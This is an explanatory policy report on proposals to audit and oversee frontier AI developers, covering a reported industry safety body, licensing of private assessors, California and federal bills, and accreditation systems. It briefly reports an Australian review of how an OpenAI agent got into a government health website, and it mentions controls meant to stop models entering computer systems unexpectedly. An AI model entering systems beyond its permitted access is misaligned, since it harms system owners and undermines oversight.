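The details come from unnamed sources. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Stan's article, published four days later, said the outlet that ran it had not verified The Information's report.

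Some websites have since said that SAFA has launched, but neither the companies nor any major news organisation appears to have announced a launch. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) were still discussing a FINRA for AI as an idea on 2 December, in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*.

### What SAFA would reportedly do

Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* lists four functions from The Information's report:

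- SAFA would support outside organisations that test models before release, and set standards for the tests.
- It would write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents.
- It would define what developers' voluntary safety commitments mean in practice.
- It would set qualifications for the independent auditors who assess models and developers.

The third function would fill a gap. For example, nobody had defined the "employee-like access" that OpenAI promised its evaluators. If several companies had agreed on a definition in advance, it would have been possible to check whether OpenAI kept its promise. But a shared definition could also have weakened the promise, if the companies had settled on whatever the most reluctant of them would accept.

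The working group has not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but some members think it has too few resources. CAISI has also been unstable. Its director resigned in July after about three months, and Kahn writes that the administration had earlier replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic.

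### Letting developers decide who may audit them

Developers know better than most people what an auditor of frontier AI needs to understand. But they could also write sensible-sounding qualifications that keep out the auditors they fear. For example, if SAFA required three years' experience with frontier models, it would favour developers' former employees. Requiring auditors to accept the developers' standard confidentiality terms would exclude those who insist on publishing their findings.

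The power to disqualify an auditor would also make honesty more expensive. In the earlier example, reporting bad news cost an auditor an average of $1.2 million in future work from one client. Suppose the auditor has five other developers as clients, each worth $3 million, and a harsh report raises its chance of disqualification by ten percentage points. The average cost of honesty then rises by $1.5 million, to $2.7 million. If concealment has a 5% chance of being discovered, the auditor must stand to lose $54 million on discovery, instead of $24 million, for lying to cost as much on average as honesty.

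A shared qualification could still stop a developer from hiring an incompetent firm that is easy to please. SAFA's qualifications will probably come too late for the auditors that six companies have promised to appoint by the end of December. Developers could keep the benefit of a shared qualification and reduce the conflict of interest by paying for the scheme but leaving its decisions to people with no ties to the companies, under published criteria and with a right of appeal.

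A related problem is that the reported shortlist of scientific advisers includes Beth Barnes, founder and chief executive of METR, which has teams working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's report, adds that the group had not formally approached some of the people on its lists. Barnes may therefore not have been involved in the idea.

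If Barnes did advise SAFA, she could influence the qualifications that METR and its rivals would have to meet. She would also be advising SAFA as METR's chief executive, and METR might find a serious fault at one of the companies that founded SAFA and help run it. METR takes no money from AI companies, so a fee from SAFA, which they fund, would be hard to reconcile with that policy. An unpaid role would avoid the financial tie but not the close relationship.

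Barnes could recuse herself from decisions about auditors and about any incident METR had investigated. She could still advise on how to test models, where her knowledge would be most useful, although even there she might be judging methods METR had devised.

Paul Christiano, another reported candidate, recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation and also advises CAISI. He could step aside from a case about OpenAI, but not from work on every general standard.

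### How SAFA differs from FINRA

Hassabis's proposal borrowed most of FINRA's structure. SAFA, as The Information's sources describe it, would have much less of it.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Practically indispensable for brokerages | Voluntary testing at first; later, models must pass to go on sale in the US | Undecided |
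| Board | Public governors outnumber industry ones | Independent majority | Balance of seats not reported |
| Money | Members' fees | Mostly from industry | Not reported |
| Discipline | Fines and exclusion from the market | No US sales for a failed model, once testing is compulsory | Powers not set out |
| Approval of rules | The SEC | Federal oversight, by an unnamed agency | No government oversight |

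The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, explains that FINRA can investigate its members, fine them and shut them out of the market. A brokerage pays the fine because it can hardly do business outside FINRA. If an AI developer released a model without the tests it had agreed to, SAFA could expel the developer, but the developer would go on selling the same model. SAFA could write fines into a membership contract, but a company facing a large one might leave instead.

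Outside pressure could make up for part of this. Hospitals and banks could refuse to buy from developers outside SAFA, and the government might bring a case against a company that deceived customers by advertising its compliance while ignoring the rules. US nuclear operators have kept a voluntary body strong for decades, but a regulator and insurers back it.

FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed as well as its own rules. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that the SEC oversees and approves FINRA's work, and that federal courts have tied FINRA's legitimacy to this supervision. According to the Cato Institute, the SEC has become steadily more involved in how such bodies operate. By contrast, nobody outside the industry could reject a weak SAFA rule, such as a passing score that every founder's current model already met.

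SAFA could copy FINRA's public majority without any change in the law. That would help, but Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn of "composition drift" in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*: public members acquire new interests, and the board's priorities shift with them. A public member of SAFA's board who began consulting for a developer would still occupy a public seat. The board would need to check members' interests throughout their terms, not only when it appointed them.

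FINRA's fees are harder to copy because SAFA's founders could leave and stop paying, which brokerages can't easily do. If the three companies paid equal shares, losing one would cut the budget by a third. Nguyen and colleagues suggest multi-year agreements that tie a company's funding to access to its models, including unreleased ones, so that the company couldn't quietly withdraw either.

Even with all these powers, FINRA has a mixed record. Its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, has said that some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than obeying the rules. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms, thought at least 13 deserved the label. SLCG's clients may benefit from criticism of brokerages, and its count relied on public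 information, but it is hard to believe that FINRA labelled no firms simply because it was selecting carefully. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, expects a similar body for AI to be even weaker without a public agency behind it.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the Appia Foundation

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have already founded an industry body for safety, the Frontier Model Forum, whose aims include safety standards. According to 李, SAFA's planners want a body with more power to get things done and a direct role in testing. A person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies to answer public concern about risks.

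The Appia Foundation, which OpenAI supports, would do a narrower job. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* explains that Appia will turn international standards and established frameworks into practical criteria for third-party assessments. For example, a standard might require a developer to "manage risks to users", and Appia's specification could list the records an assessor should expect to see. Appia's work covers models, infrastructure and applications.

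SAFA's testing standards could cover the same models as Appia's specifications. If the two disagreed, a developer could choose whichever was easier to meet. SAFA could avoid this by adopting Appia's criteria where they exist and writing its own only for risks specific to frontier models.

Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work into three parts. Only non-industry money would fund the specifications that define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Companies would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. This would give developers a useful role without letting them buy influence over the passing score, but someone else would have to fund the specifications. Under Hassabis's proposal, one body would do all three jobs, mostly with industry money.

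### Why start without the government?

The main argument for SAFA is that no federal law yet does the same job. Bills in Congress would require independent audits and incident reports, but none has become law, according to Tam in *United States*. State laws do only part of the job. California already makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and Illinois will require annual audits starting in 2028.

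In June a federal export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. An agreed set of tests would have given both sides some evidence to argue about, though the government could still have ignored it.

Industry can also move faster than a regulator. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that frontier AI moves faster than federal rulemaking. Hassabis suggests updating the tests every quarter at first, which few public agencies could do. Developers also have the computing power to test these models and employ many of the people who know how.

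Nguyen and colleagues accept that industry can supply most of the missing money and staff. But they argue that it can't supply its own neutral convener, and that independent institutions should help draft the design from the start. This objection is easier to meet before SAFA opens than after its founders have chosen the chair.

thezvi's *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, as disappointed that the body proposed in Hassabis's essay would evaluate whether models are dangerous "with no plan for what to do once they are". Hassabis does offer a partial plan, since models that fail the body's tests would eventually be kept off the US market and it could coordinate a slowdown. The reports about SAFA mention neither power.

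### The cartel charge

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that Altman defended coordination as a way to give companies enough time to develop AI safely. His defence doesn't address Gomez's objection about who gets a say.

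Hassabis's proposal answers this better, because it exempts models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*, this sidesteps the accusation of capture, but that holds only while a company stays small. A rival would come under the rules as soon as it caught up with the founders, who would have helped to write the threshold and the tests.

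The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that only large, established companies can easily afford burdensome rules. If testing a model cost $10 million, Google would barely notice, but a start-up with $100 million would spend a tenth of its money. SAFA could reduce this advantage by scaling fees to revenue and giving smaller developers seats before they reach the threshold.

### Meta and the open-model developers

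Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Nvidia's Jensen Huang also opposed new rules. SAFA partly answers their objection by leaving the government out, but this also means it can't force Meta and Nvidia to take part. Both companies have promised to hire external auditors, so they could end up choosing from a list approved by three competitors.

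The sources expect SAFA's first round of assessments to leave out Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights (the numbers that make a model work) anyone can download. SAFA could include them later if their models reached its thresholds. Hassabis's July proposal was broader and covered both open and closed frontier models.

Standards that left out open models would have a serious gap. If a test finds a dangerous ability after release, the developer of a closed model can withdraw it or add a safeguard, but the developer of an open model cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. It would also be unfair to hold open-model developers to rules they had no say in writing. A committee of closed developers might, for example, require companies to monitor their users, which the maker of a downloadable model usually cannot do. Open-source representatives on the board, as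 Hassabis proposed, could point this out while the rule was still a draft.

### Antitrust

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that limit competition. A common safety test is easier to defend than a joint slowdown, since companies that use the same test can still compete on price, quality and release dates. A slowdown delays new products for everyone, and a cartel could profit from the same delay.

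The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. The suit is not about SAFA, but it could make the companies' lawyers more cautious about any joint project, especially one that might later coordinate the pace of development.

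Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and proposes a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

SAFA's power over auditors and thresholds could create a separate antitrust risk. If buyers began to insist on SAFA's approval, a rival that failed to get it could argue that the founders had shut it out of the market. Open membership, published criteria and an independent appeal would help SAFA defend itself and address some of Gomez's complaint. SAFA's own staff could collect confidential test results, so the companies never saw one another's release plans.

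### Would a voluntary body delay a binding law?

Senator Bernie Sanders responded to the companies' plans by calling for "binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry". In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, accepts self-regulation only as one part of AI regulation. The danger is that legislators will see a new body with eminent leaders and decide they can move on to other issues.

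The founders reply that they still want a law. Hassabis's proposal leads to compulsory testing, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for AI legislation. But a company can support legislation in general and still prefer a weak bill. Ramzanali and Lenhart object that a draft Anthropic privately shared with lawmakers would override state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the draft.

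Voluntary standards could also speed up legislation by giving legislators tests that developers have already tried. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, sees the practical case for starting voluntarily, but wants independent audits of whether companies meet the standards and a clear roadmap to compulsory rules. Hassabis would make the tests compulsory once they were "effective and robust", but in his essay he gives no deadline and does not say who would judge. SAFA's founders could put a deadline in its charter and name someone outside the industry to decide whether the tests work.

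## Should governments license private AI assessors?

A voluntary body such as SAFA can't force a developer to accept an audit, and governments employ few people who could do one. Licensing private assessors is meant to solve both problems. A government decides how safe AI must be, private firms check whether developers reach that level, and a firm that checks badly loses its licence. California enacted a voluntary scheme along these lines in September 2026, and a bill in Congress would require the largest developers to use licensed assessors.

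### A market in regulation

The theory comes from Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), they propose that governments make companies buy regulation from private firms:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants but not the method. For banks, it might set a minimum level of access to credit.
2. Private firms apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve the outcome. The government licenses several, so that they compete for customers.
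3. Each company must hire a licensed firm, which turns the outcome into technical requirements.
4. The government measures the results and withdraws the licence of any firm that falls short.

Suppose a government ruled that a model may give useful help with no more than one in 10,000 dangerous requests. One licensed firm might require a filter in front of the model, while another might require more training. Either could switch to a better method without waiting for a new law. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to draw private money into research on such methods. But Clark's employer would be a customer of these firms, so it has an interest in how strict they are.

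The scheme saves officials from writing detailed technical rules, but they still need to understand the technology. An earlier version of the paper, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), accepts that governments must be able to judge the results and must make the threat of losing a licence credible.

Fathom, a non-profit, promotes a similar plan based on independent verification organisations (IVOs). The policy analyst Keller Scholl compares the two plans in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. Developers that opted in to Fathom's plan would get partial protection from lawsuits. Hadfield and Clark's private regulators could penalise a developer and keep it as a client, but an IVO could only refuse or withdraw its approval, and would probably lose the client's fees if it did. The legal protection would also make a certificate valuable to a developer even if the check behind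 it was careless.

### Penalties that come too late

Scholl argues that competition between assessors would reward speed and leniency. Developers want quick, cheap approval and would take their business to whoever offered it. Some customers might prefer a lightly checked model, because they would bear little of the harm from a disaster. Scholl points to the credit rating agencies, which had government recognition but lost business immediately if they refused a high grade, while any punishment for giving an undeserved one came years later. Penalties can also be small. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, paid a fine of $745,000.

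A licence deters false reports less when they take longer to discover. In the example used for the earlier inequality, honesty cost an auditor an average of $1.2 million in future work, and a false report had a 5% chance of discovery. Suppose the auditor also has a licence worth $50 million, which the government would revoke on discovering the lie. If that happened immediately, lying would cost an average of $2.5 million, more than honesty. But if discovery took ten years and the auditor discounted future losses by 10% a year, losing the licence would be equivalent to losing only about $19 million today. The average cost of lying would then be just under $1 million, less than the cost of honesty.

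Rare disasters are also a poor way to tell good assessors from bad ones. Suppose a careful assessor's client has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careless assessor's client has a 3% chance. After five years, the careful assessor has a 95% chance of a clean record, but the careless one still has an 86% chance.

A developer can get a lenient assessment even if every assessor is honest. Five assessors could examine the same model and reach five different estimates of the risk. If the developer knows roughly how each one judges risk, it can hire the most optimistic.

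Supporters of licensing reply that the government would hold assessors to a public standard. Fathom (2026) argues that verifiers would be accountable for real-world outcomes, since the government could revoke a verifier's licence when its work failed. Fathom's *The Cognitive Revolution Podcast* describes the hoped-for result as a "race to the top". Hadfield and Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, concede in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that governments can do some things that markets cannot. Their case therefore depends on a capable government as well as on competition. But the power to revoke licences is not enough to answer Scholl, who expects revocation to come too late.

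A stronger reply is that governments could judge assessors by events that happen often. They could count small incidents at the developers each assessor approved, or hire testers to attack the safeguards it passed. A careless assessor might then lose its licence within a year, before any catastrophe.

Random assignment would stop developers from choosing lenient assessors, but Scholl objects that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve assessors' methods. A simple lottery would have this effect, but a government could keep assessors competing on accuracy by giving more assignments to those whose findings held up best when re-checked, much as the Gujarat experiment paid auditors more for accuracy.

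### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI assessors. Senator Jerry McNerney's Senate Bill 813 (SB 813) covers independent verification organisations, and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405) covers a registry of AI auditors.

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source. An earlier version, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), would have created a state commission for AI safety standards. The final law instead gives the work to the Government Operations Agency, which is part of the governor's administration.

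The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise and manages its conflicts of interest. An IVO may accept reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the result, and the IVO may not rely on that company for its operations or management. Each IVO must report funding changes that bear on its independence to the agency and the legislature every year.

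The scheme uses little of Hadfield and Clark's theory. No developer has to hire an IVO, and the state doesn't set a level of safety that models must reach. The listed grounds for ending an IVO's designation include conflicts of interest, misrepresentation, poor cybersecurity and incompetence. They don't include the later failure of a model that the IVO approved, though the agency could perhaps treat such a failure as evidence of incompetence.

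The law also gives developers less legal protection than Fathom had wanted. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. This makes a careless certificate less useful to a developer, but it also gives developers less reason to seek any assessment under the framework, which Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls "voluntary".

AB 1405 has firmer rules. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law unless they have registered. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets these limits:

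- Auditors may not have a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. A reasonable audit fee does not count as one by itself.
- They may not audit their own work, including any system or control that they designed or ran for the client.
- They may not assign someone who worked for the client in the previous 12 months and had a material role in the subject of the audit.
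- Individuals may not look for a job with the client, or accept one, while they are working on its audit.

The final law has a weaker rule on auditors taking jobs with their clients than an earlier version of the bill, which barred them from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. A developer can now offer an auditor a job the day after an audit, and an auditor who hopes for such an offer has a reason to be lenient.

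Licensed accountants who follow their profession's own code are exempt from these limits, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. Other auditors who break the law can lose their registration and be referred to the attorney general. Auditors must give their report to the client, but the law doesn't require the client to publish it, so a company could pay for a registered audit without giving the public any assurance.

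### What the governor's experts recommended

On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up both laws and asked a group of experts for stronger measures within two months. The ideas under consideration included placing an IVO inside each frontier company (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026).

The group reported on 18 November. Its four members were Hadfield, Stanford professor Rob Reich, and former White House officials Alondra Nelson and Jason Goldman. They wanted the state, not the companies, to set baseline standards, and they wanted independent testing to be compulsory throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

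CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the group also wanted California to license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or technical skill. This is close to the theory of regulatory markets that Hadfield helped develop. But the group also suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, which would remove the customer choice that drives such markets.

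At a California Senate hearing, Rif Saurous of METR described the "soft pressure" on auditors to stay on good terms with AI companies. That pressure would ease if the state chose the auditor and the law guaranteed access, because the companies would have less power to punish a frank report.

The group also proposed a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, to fund a public computing service called CalCompute. This could undermine its other recommendations, because developers could reduce the surcharge by ordering smaller audits. At a hypothetical rate of 10%, a $3 million audit would cost the developer another $300,000. A charge based on the developer's revenue would raise money without encouraging smaller audits.

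California has not adopted any of these recommendations. The legislature returns on 7 December 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and emergency shutdown powers, but he does not mention auditors in the pledge that CalMatters quotes.

### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

The main federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the US House of Representatives in July. It has two levels of outside checking.

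Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. Each developer would choose its own auditor, who would not need a licence. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result.

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to retain a licensed IVO to judge whether the safety framework itself was good enough. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs, after finding that each had shown its independence from the AI industry.

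The bill follows the regulatory-market theory more closely than California's law does because it sets an outcome that developers must achieve. A developer's safeguards must be strong enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means a material risk that certain kinds of incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. But nobody has a reliable way to weigh, say, faster medical research against a small chance of a biological attack. Two competent assessors could easily disagree, which would help a developer looking for an optimistic one.

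The rules for revoking a licence are better designed. An IVO loses its licence if a model it has verified falls short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. An IVO therefore protects its licence by reporting faults. It must also report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time so the developer can't ask for a gentler version first.

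The Under Secretary could order a new assessment at any time to reproduce earlier findings, which is the bill's best answer to Scholl. Regular re-checks would make it more likely that a false report is caught early, as surprise re-checks did in Gujarat. But the bill sets no minimum number of re-checks, so a busy or reluctant official might order none.

Licensed IVOs would be almost immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe. Someone who was seriously injured, or the family of someone who died, could sue only for wilful misconduct, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, small evaluators might leave the market, because one claim could bankrupt them. But with this much immunity, a careless IVO would have little to lose except its licence. The bill's section on verification fines developers up to $1 million a day for each violation, but it sets no fine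 for assessors.

The Next Web reported in October 2026 that a draft bill Anthropic privately shared with lawmakers would not require evaluators to have a licence and would let the government block a model only if it showed a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Without licences, the government could not remove a bad evaluator from the market.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would hire its own IVO. Anthropic has gone further on payment, endorsing the idea of having companies and governments pool the money for evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Congress could combine the two approaches by licensing the assessors and paying them from a common fund.

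Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, thinks private audits are not enough and wants compulsory government review of the most advanced models, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a piece in the opinion newsletter amuse on X that draws on Washington Examiner reports. The piece itself warns that a shortage of licensed assessors could create long queues and keep new companies out.

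The FRONTIER Act could also displace some state rules. Trahan's office told Saxena (2026), for *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that the bill would take over the area covered by frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

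### The White House accord

President Trump has asked for voluntary commitments instead of a law. In September 2026 he urged leading AI companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a safety accord. On 3 December his officials met six companies that had signed it, and CNA (2026) lists what the White House said they had agreed to do:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It will also announce how it plans to introduce internal controls, such as checks that models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways.
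- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet by then to review its compliance with the accord.

These milestones do not define what makes an auditor independent. They do not limit other business between the auditor and the company or set a cooling-off period for staff. Nor do they guarantee the auditor access, a right to publish or protection against dismissal. A company could therefore hire a consultancy that helped design its safeguards and describe the consultancy as external.

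Companies can hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may sign a contract without knowing what it will have to check. Each company also has its own internal standards, so unless the companies agree on common ones, an auditor could find that six developers all comply while each does something different.

The accord could still help, because it gives the companies a public deadline. If a company chose an evaluator with the right to publish, as Anthropic has already done with METR, outsiders would learn something about the company's safety practices. But the administration has not said how it will monitor the companies, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*.

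The table compares the American schemes.

| Scheme | Must developers take part? | Who picks the assessor? | Who pays? | How could the assessor lose its status? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark's theory | Yes | Developer, from licensed firms | Developer | By missing the government's outcomes |
| SB 813 | No | Developer | Developer, at market rates | Through conflicts of interest, false statements, incompetence or poor security |
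| California expert group | Yes | Possibly the state | Developer, plus a surcharge | By lacking independence or expertise |
| FRONTIER Act, largest developers | Yes | Developer, from licensed firms | Developer | By losing its independence, breaking its plan or missing faults |
| White House accord | Only if they sign | Developer | Developer | It has no licence to lose |

### Australia and the joint statement

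Other governments are moving towards compulsory checks. On 10 November 2026 Australia announced that it would legislate safety rules for every frontier AI company that wants to operate there. It also released the findings of a review into how an OpenAI agent had got into a government health website.

Under the plan, companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, report incidents rapidly and publish safety frameworks. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. The law firm Piper Alderman notes in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) that the government has not yet defined a frontier company or said what an independent evaluation will involve. The announcement also included no draft law or start date.

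Separating the regulator from the institute that gives it technical advice could make it harder for the regulator to overlook a fault for political reasons, because the institute would know what it had advised. But this would work only if the institute could publish its advice.

Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, according to the Finnish foreign ministry. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, told Jefferson Public Radio that medium-sized countries could combine their economic influence with California's to persuade the largest developers to accept such rules. A developer might give up one small market to avoid an audit, but it would lose much more money by giving up 30.

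Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology thinks an international framework will be very hard to create until the United States has its own. He also warns that companies tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. Bauer-Kahan believes that strong legal requirements can prevent tests done just for show. Both could be right, since a law that required only an audit would be easy to satisfy, and guaranteeing access and re-checks would make it harder to evade.

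### An auditor of auditors

Licensing controls who may enter the market, but someone still has to check the assessors' work. Brundage and colleagues propose a PCAOB-style "auditor of auditors" to do this. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and it should be able to keep up with the private sector because it would be a non-profit outside the civil service.

Such a body could inspect audits soon after they are finished, as the PCAOB does, instead of waiting for a disaster. In the earlier example, the average cost of lying fell to just under $1 million when discovery took ten years. If the body re-examined a random fifth of audits within a year and caught every false report it checked, that cost would rise to about $9 million, well above the $1.2 million cost of honesty.

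To repeat an AI evaluation, the body would need the same model version and safeguards, so a law would have to make developers preserve them. The FRONTIER Act already requires developers and IVOs to keep the materials that support each report for at least five years, although it doesn't specifically mention keeping a copy of the model.

Brundage and colleagues also want legal protection for auditors, but only for those who follow established best practice. This is a better incentive than the FRONTIER Act's near-immunity, which covers any IVO that had a licence at the time of the assessment. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund public reviews of how good AI audits are. These reviews could start without a law and would help buyers identify careless auditors.

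### Who would keep the overseer independent?

The recent history of the US government's own testing centre, CAISI, shows how fragile a public overseer can be. The centre, which recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Department of Commerce, which would license assessors under the FRONTIER Act.

The Associated Press reports that CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. METR raised about seven times CAISI's annual budget in six months, and the PCAOB's planned budget for 2027 is 35 times as large as CAISI's. With so little money, an overseer would struggle to repeat even a few expensive evaluations or to hire people whom developers also want.

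CAISSI has had no permanent director since the last one resigned in July, and the head of its parent institute is filling in. It has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House didn't answer specific questions about CAISSI. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but without published reports outsiders couldn't tell whether the extra money had come with pressure to soften the findings.

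Fathom's plan relies on separating the facts about a model's safety from political decisions about what to do, but Scholl points out that strong evidence for the safety of vaccines has not kept them out of politics. A government could protect a favoured developer by licensing a lenient assessor, or punish a critic by withdrawing an honest assessor's licence.

The FRONTIER Act contains some protection against political influence over licensing. Expert panels could advise the Under Secretary on licences, and the GAO, which works for Congress and not the president, would report every year on whether the assessors were independent of the AI industry. But the report would not cover whether the Under Secretary was independent of politicians. The Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee, would appoint the Under Secretary, who would grant and revoke licences.

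The bill also makes it easy for the Under Secretary to delay the whole scheme. The largest developers would not need an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with capacity to take on a client. If the Under Secretary never licensed one, the requirement would never take effect. Congress could prevent this by setting a fixed start date and requiring the government to carry out the assessments itself if no private firm had qualified by then.

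Funding is another weakness of the bill, which charges large developers a fee that covers only the cost of registering them. A wider levy, like the one that funds the PCAOB, could pay for licensing and re-checks without relying on Congress for money each year. The levy would not be enough on its own, since the SEC has been able to approve cuts to the PCAOB's budget and replace most of its board. Fixed terms for board members would help only if the law also limited the reasons for removing them early.

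The cheapest protection may be a law requiring the overseer to publish its reasons whenever it grants, refuses or revokes a licence, along with the results of its re-checks, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. Several overseers could also check one another. If California, the US federal government and Australia each examined the same assessor and only one approved it, that government would have to explain what the other two had missed.

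## How do accreditation and EU law check the assessors?

Most plans to license AI assessors have not been put into practice, but two older systems for checking private assessors already cover some AI work. National accreditation bodies examine the organisations that issue certificates, and EU governments designate the assessors who may approve certain risky products. The EU designation system has failed badly at least once. A designated German assessor visited a French company eight times in ten years and never discovered that it was filling breast implants with industrial silicone.

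### Who certifies the certifier?

Suppose a company that makes hiring software wants a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI work. It hires a certification body, whose auditors examine its policies and records and interview its staff. According to IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a guide from an American accreditation body, certification normally runs in three-year cycles, and the auditors must return at least once a calendar year until recertification is due.

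The certifier has to follow standards too. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers everyone who certifies management systems, whether for quality, the environment or AI. ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July 2025, adds requirements for those who certify AI management. The rest of the chain looks like this:

| Who is under examination | Who examines them | What the examiner looks for |
|---|---|---|
| The AI company | A certification body | A management system that meets ISO/IEC 42001 |
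| The certification body | A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the UK | Competence and impartiality under ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 42006 |
| The accreditation body | Accreditation bodies from other countries, through a regional group | Compliance with international rules for accreditation |

Accreditation bodies are themselves examined every four years, according to *International recognition* by IAAC, the regional group for the Americas. Those that pass can join an agreement to accept one another's work, so that a certificate from an accredited Italian certifier also counts in Australia. Two international organisations that ran such agreements merged on 1 January 2026 into Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026).

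The accreditation bodies at the top of the chain examine one another. They know the work well, but each will be examined in turn, which gives them some reason to be lenient. EU law also requires them to be independent of the certifiers they assess and free from commercial pressure.

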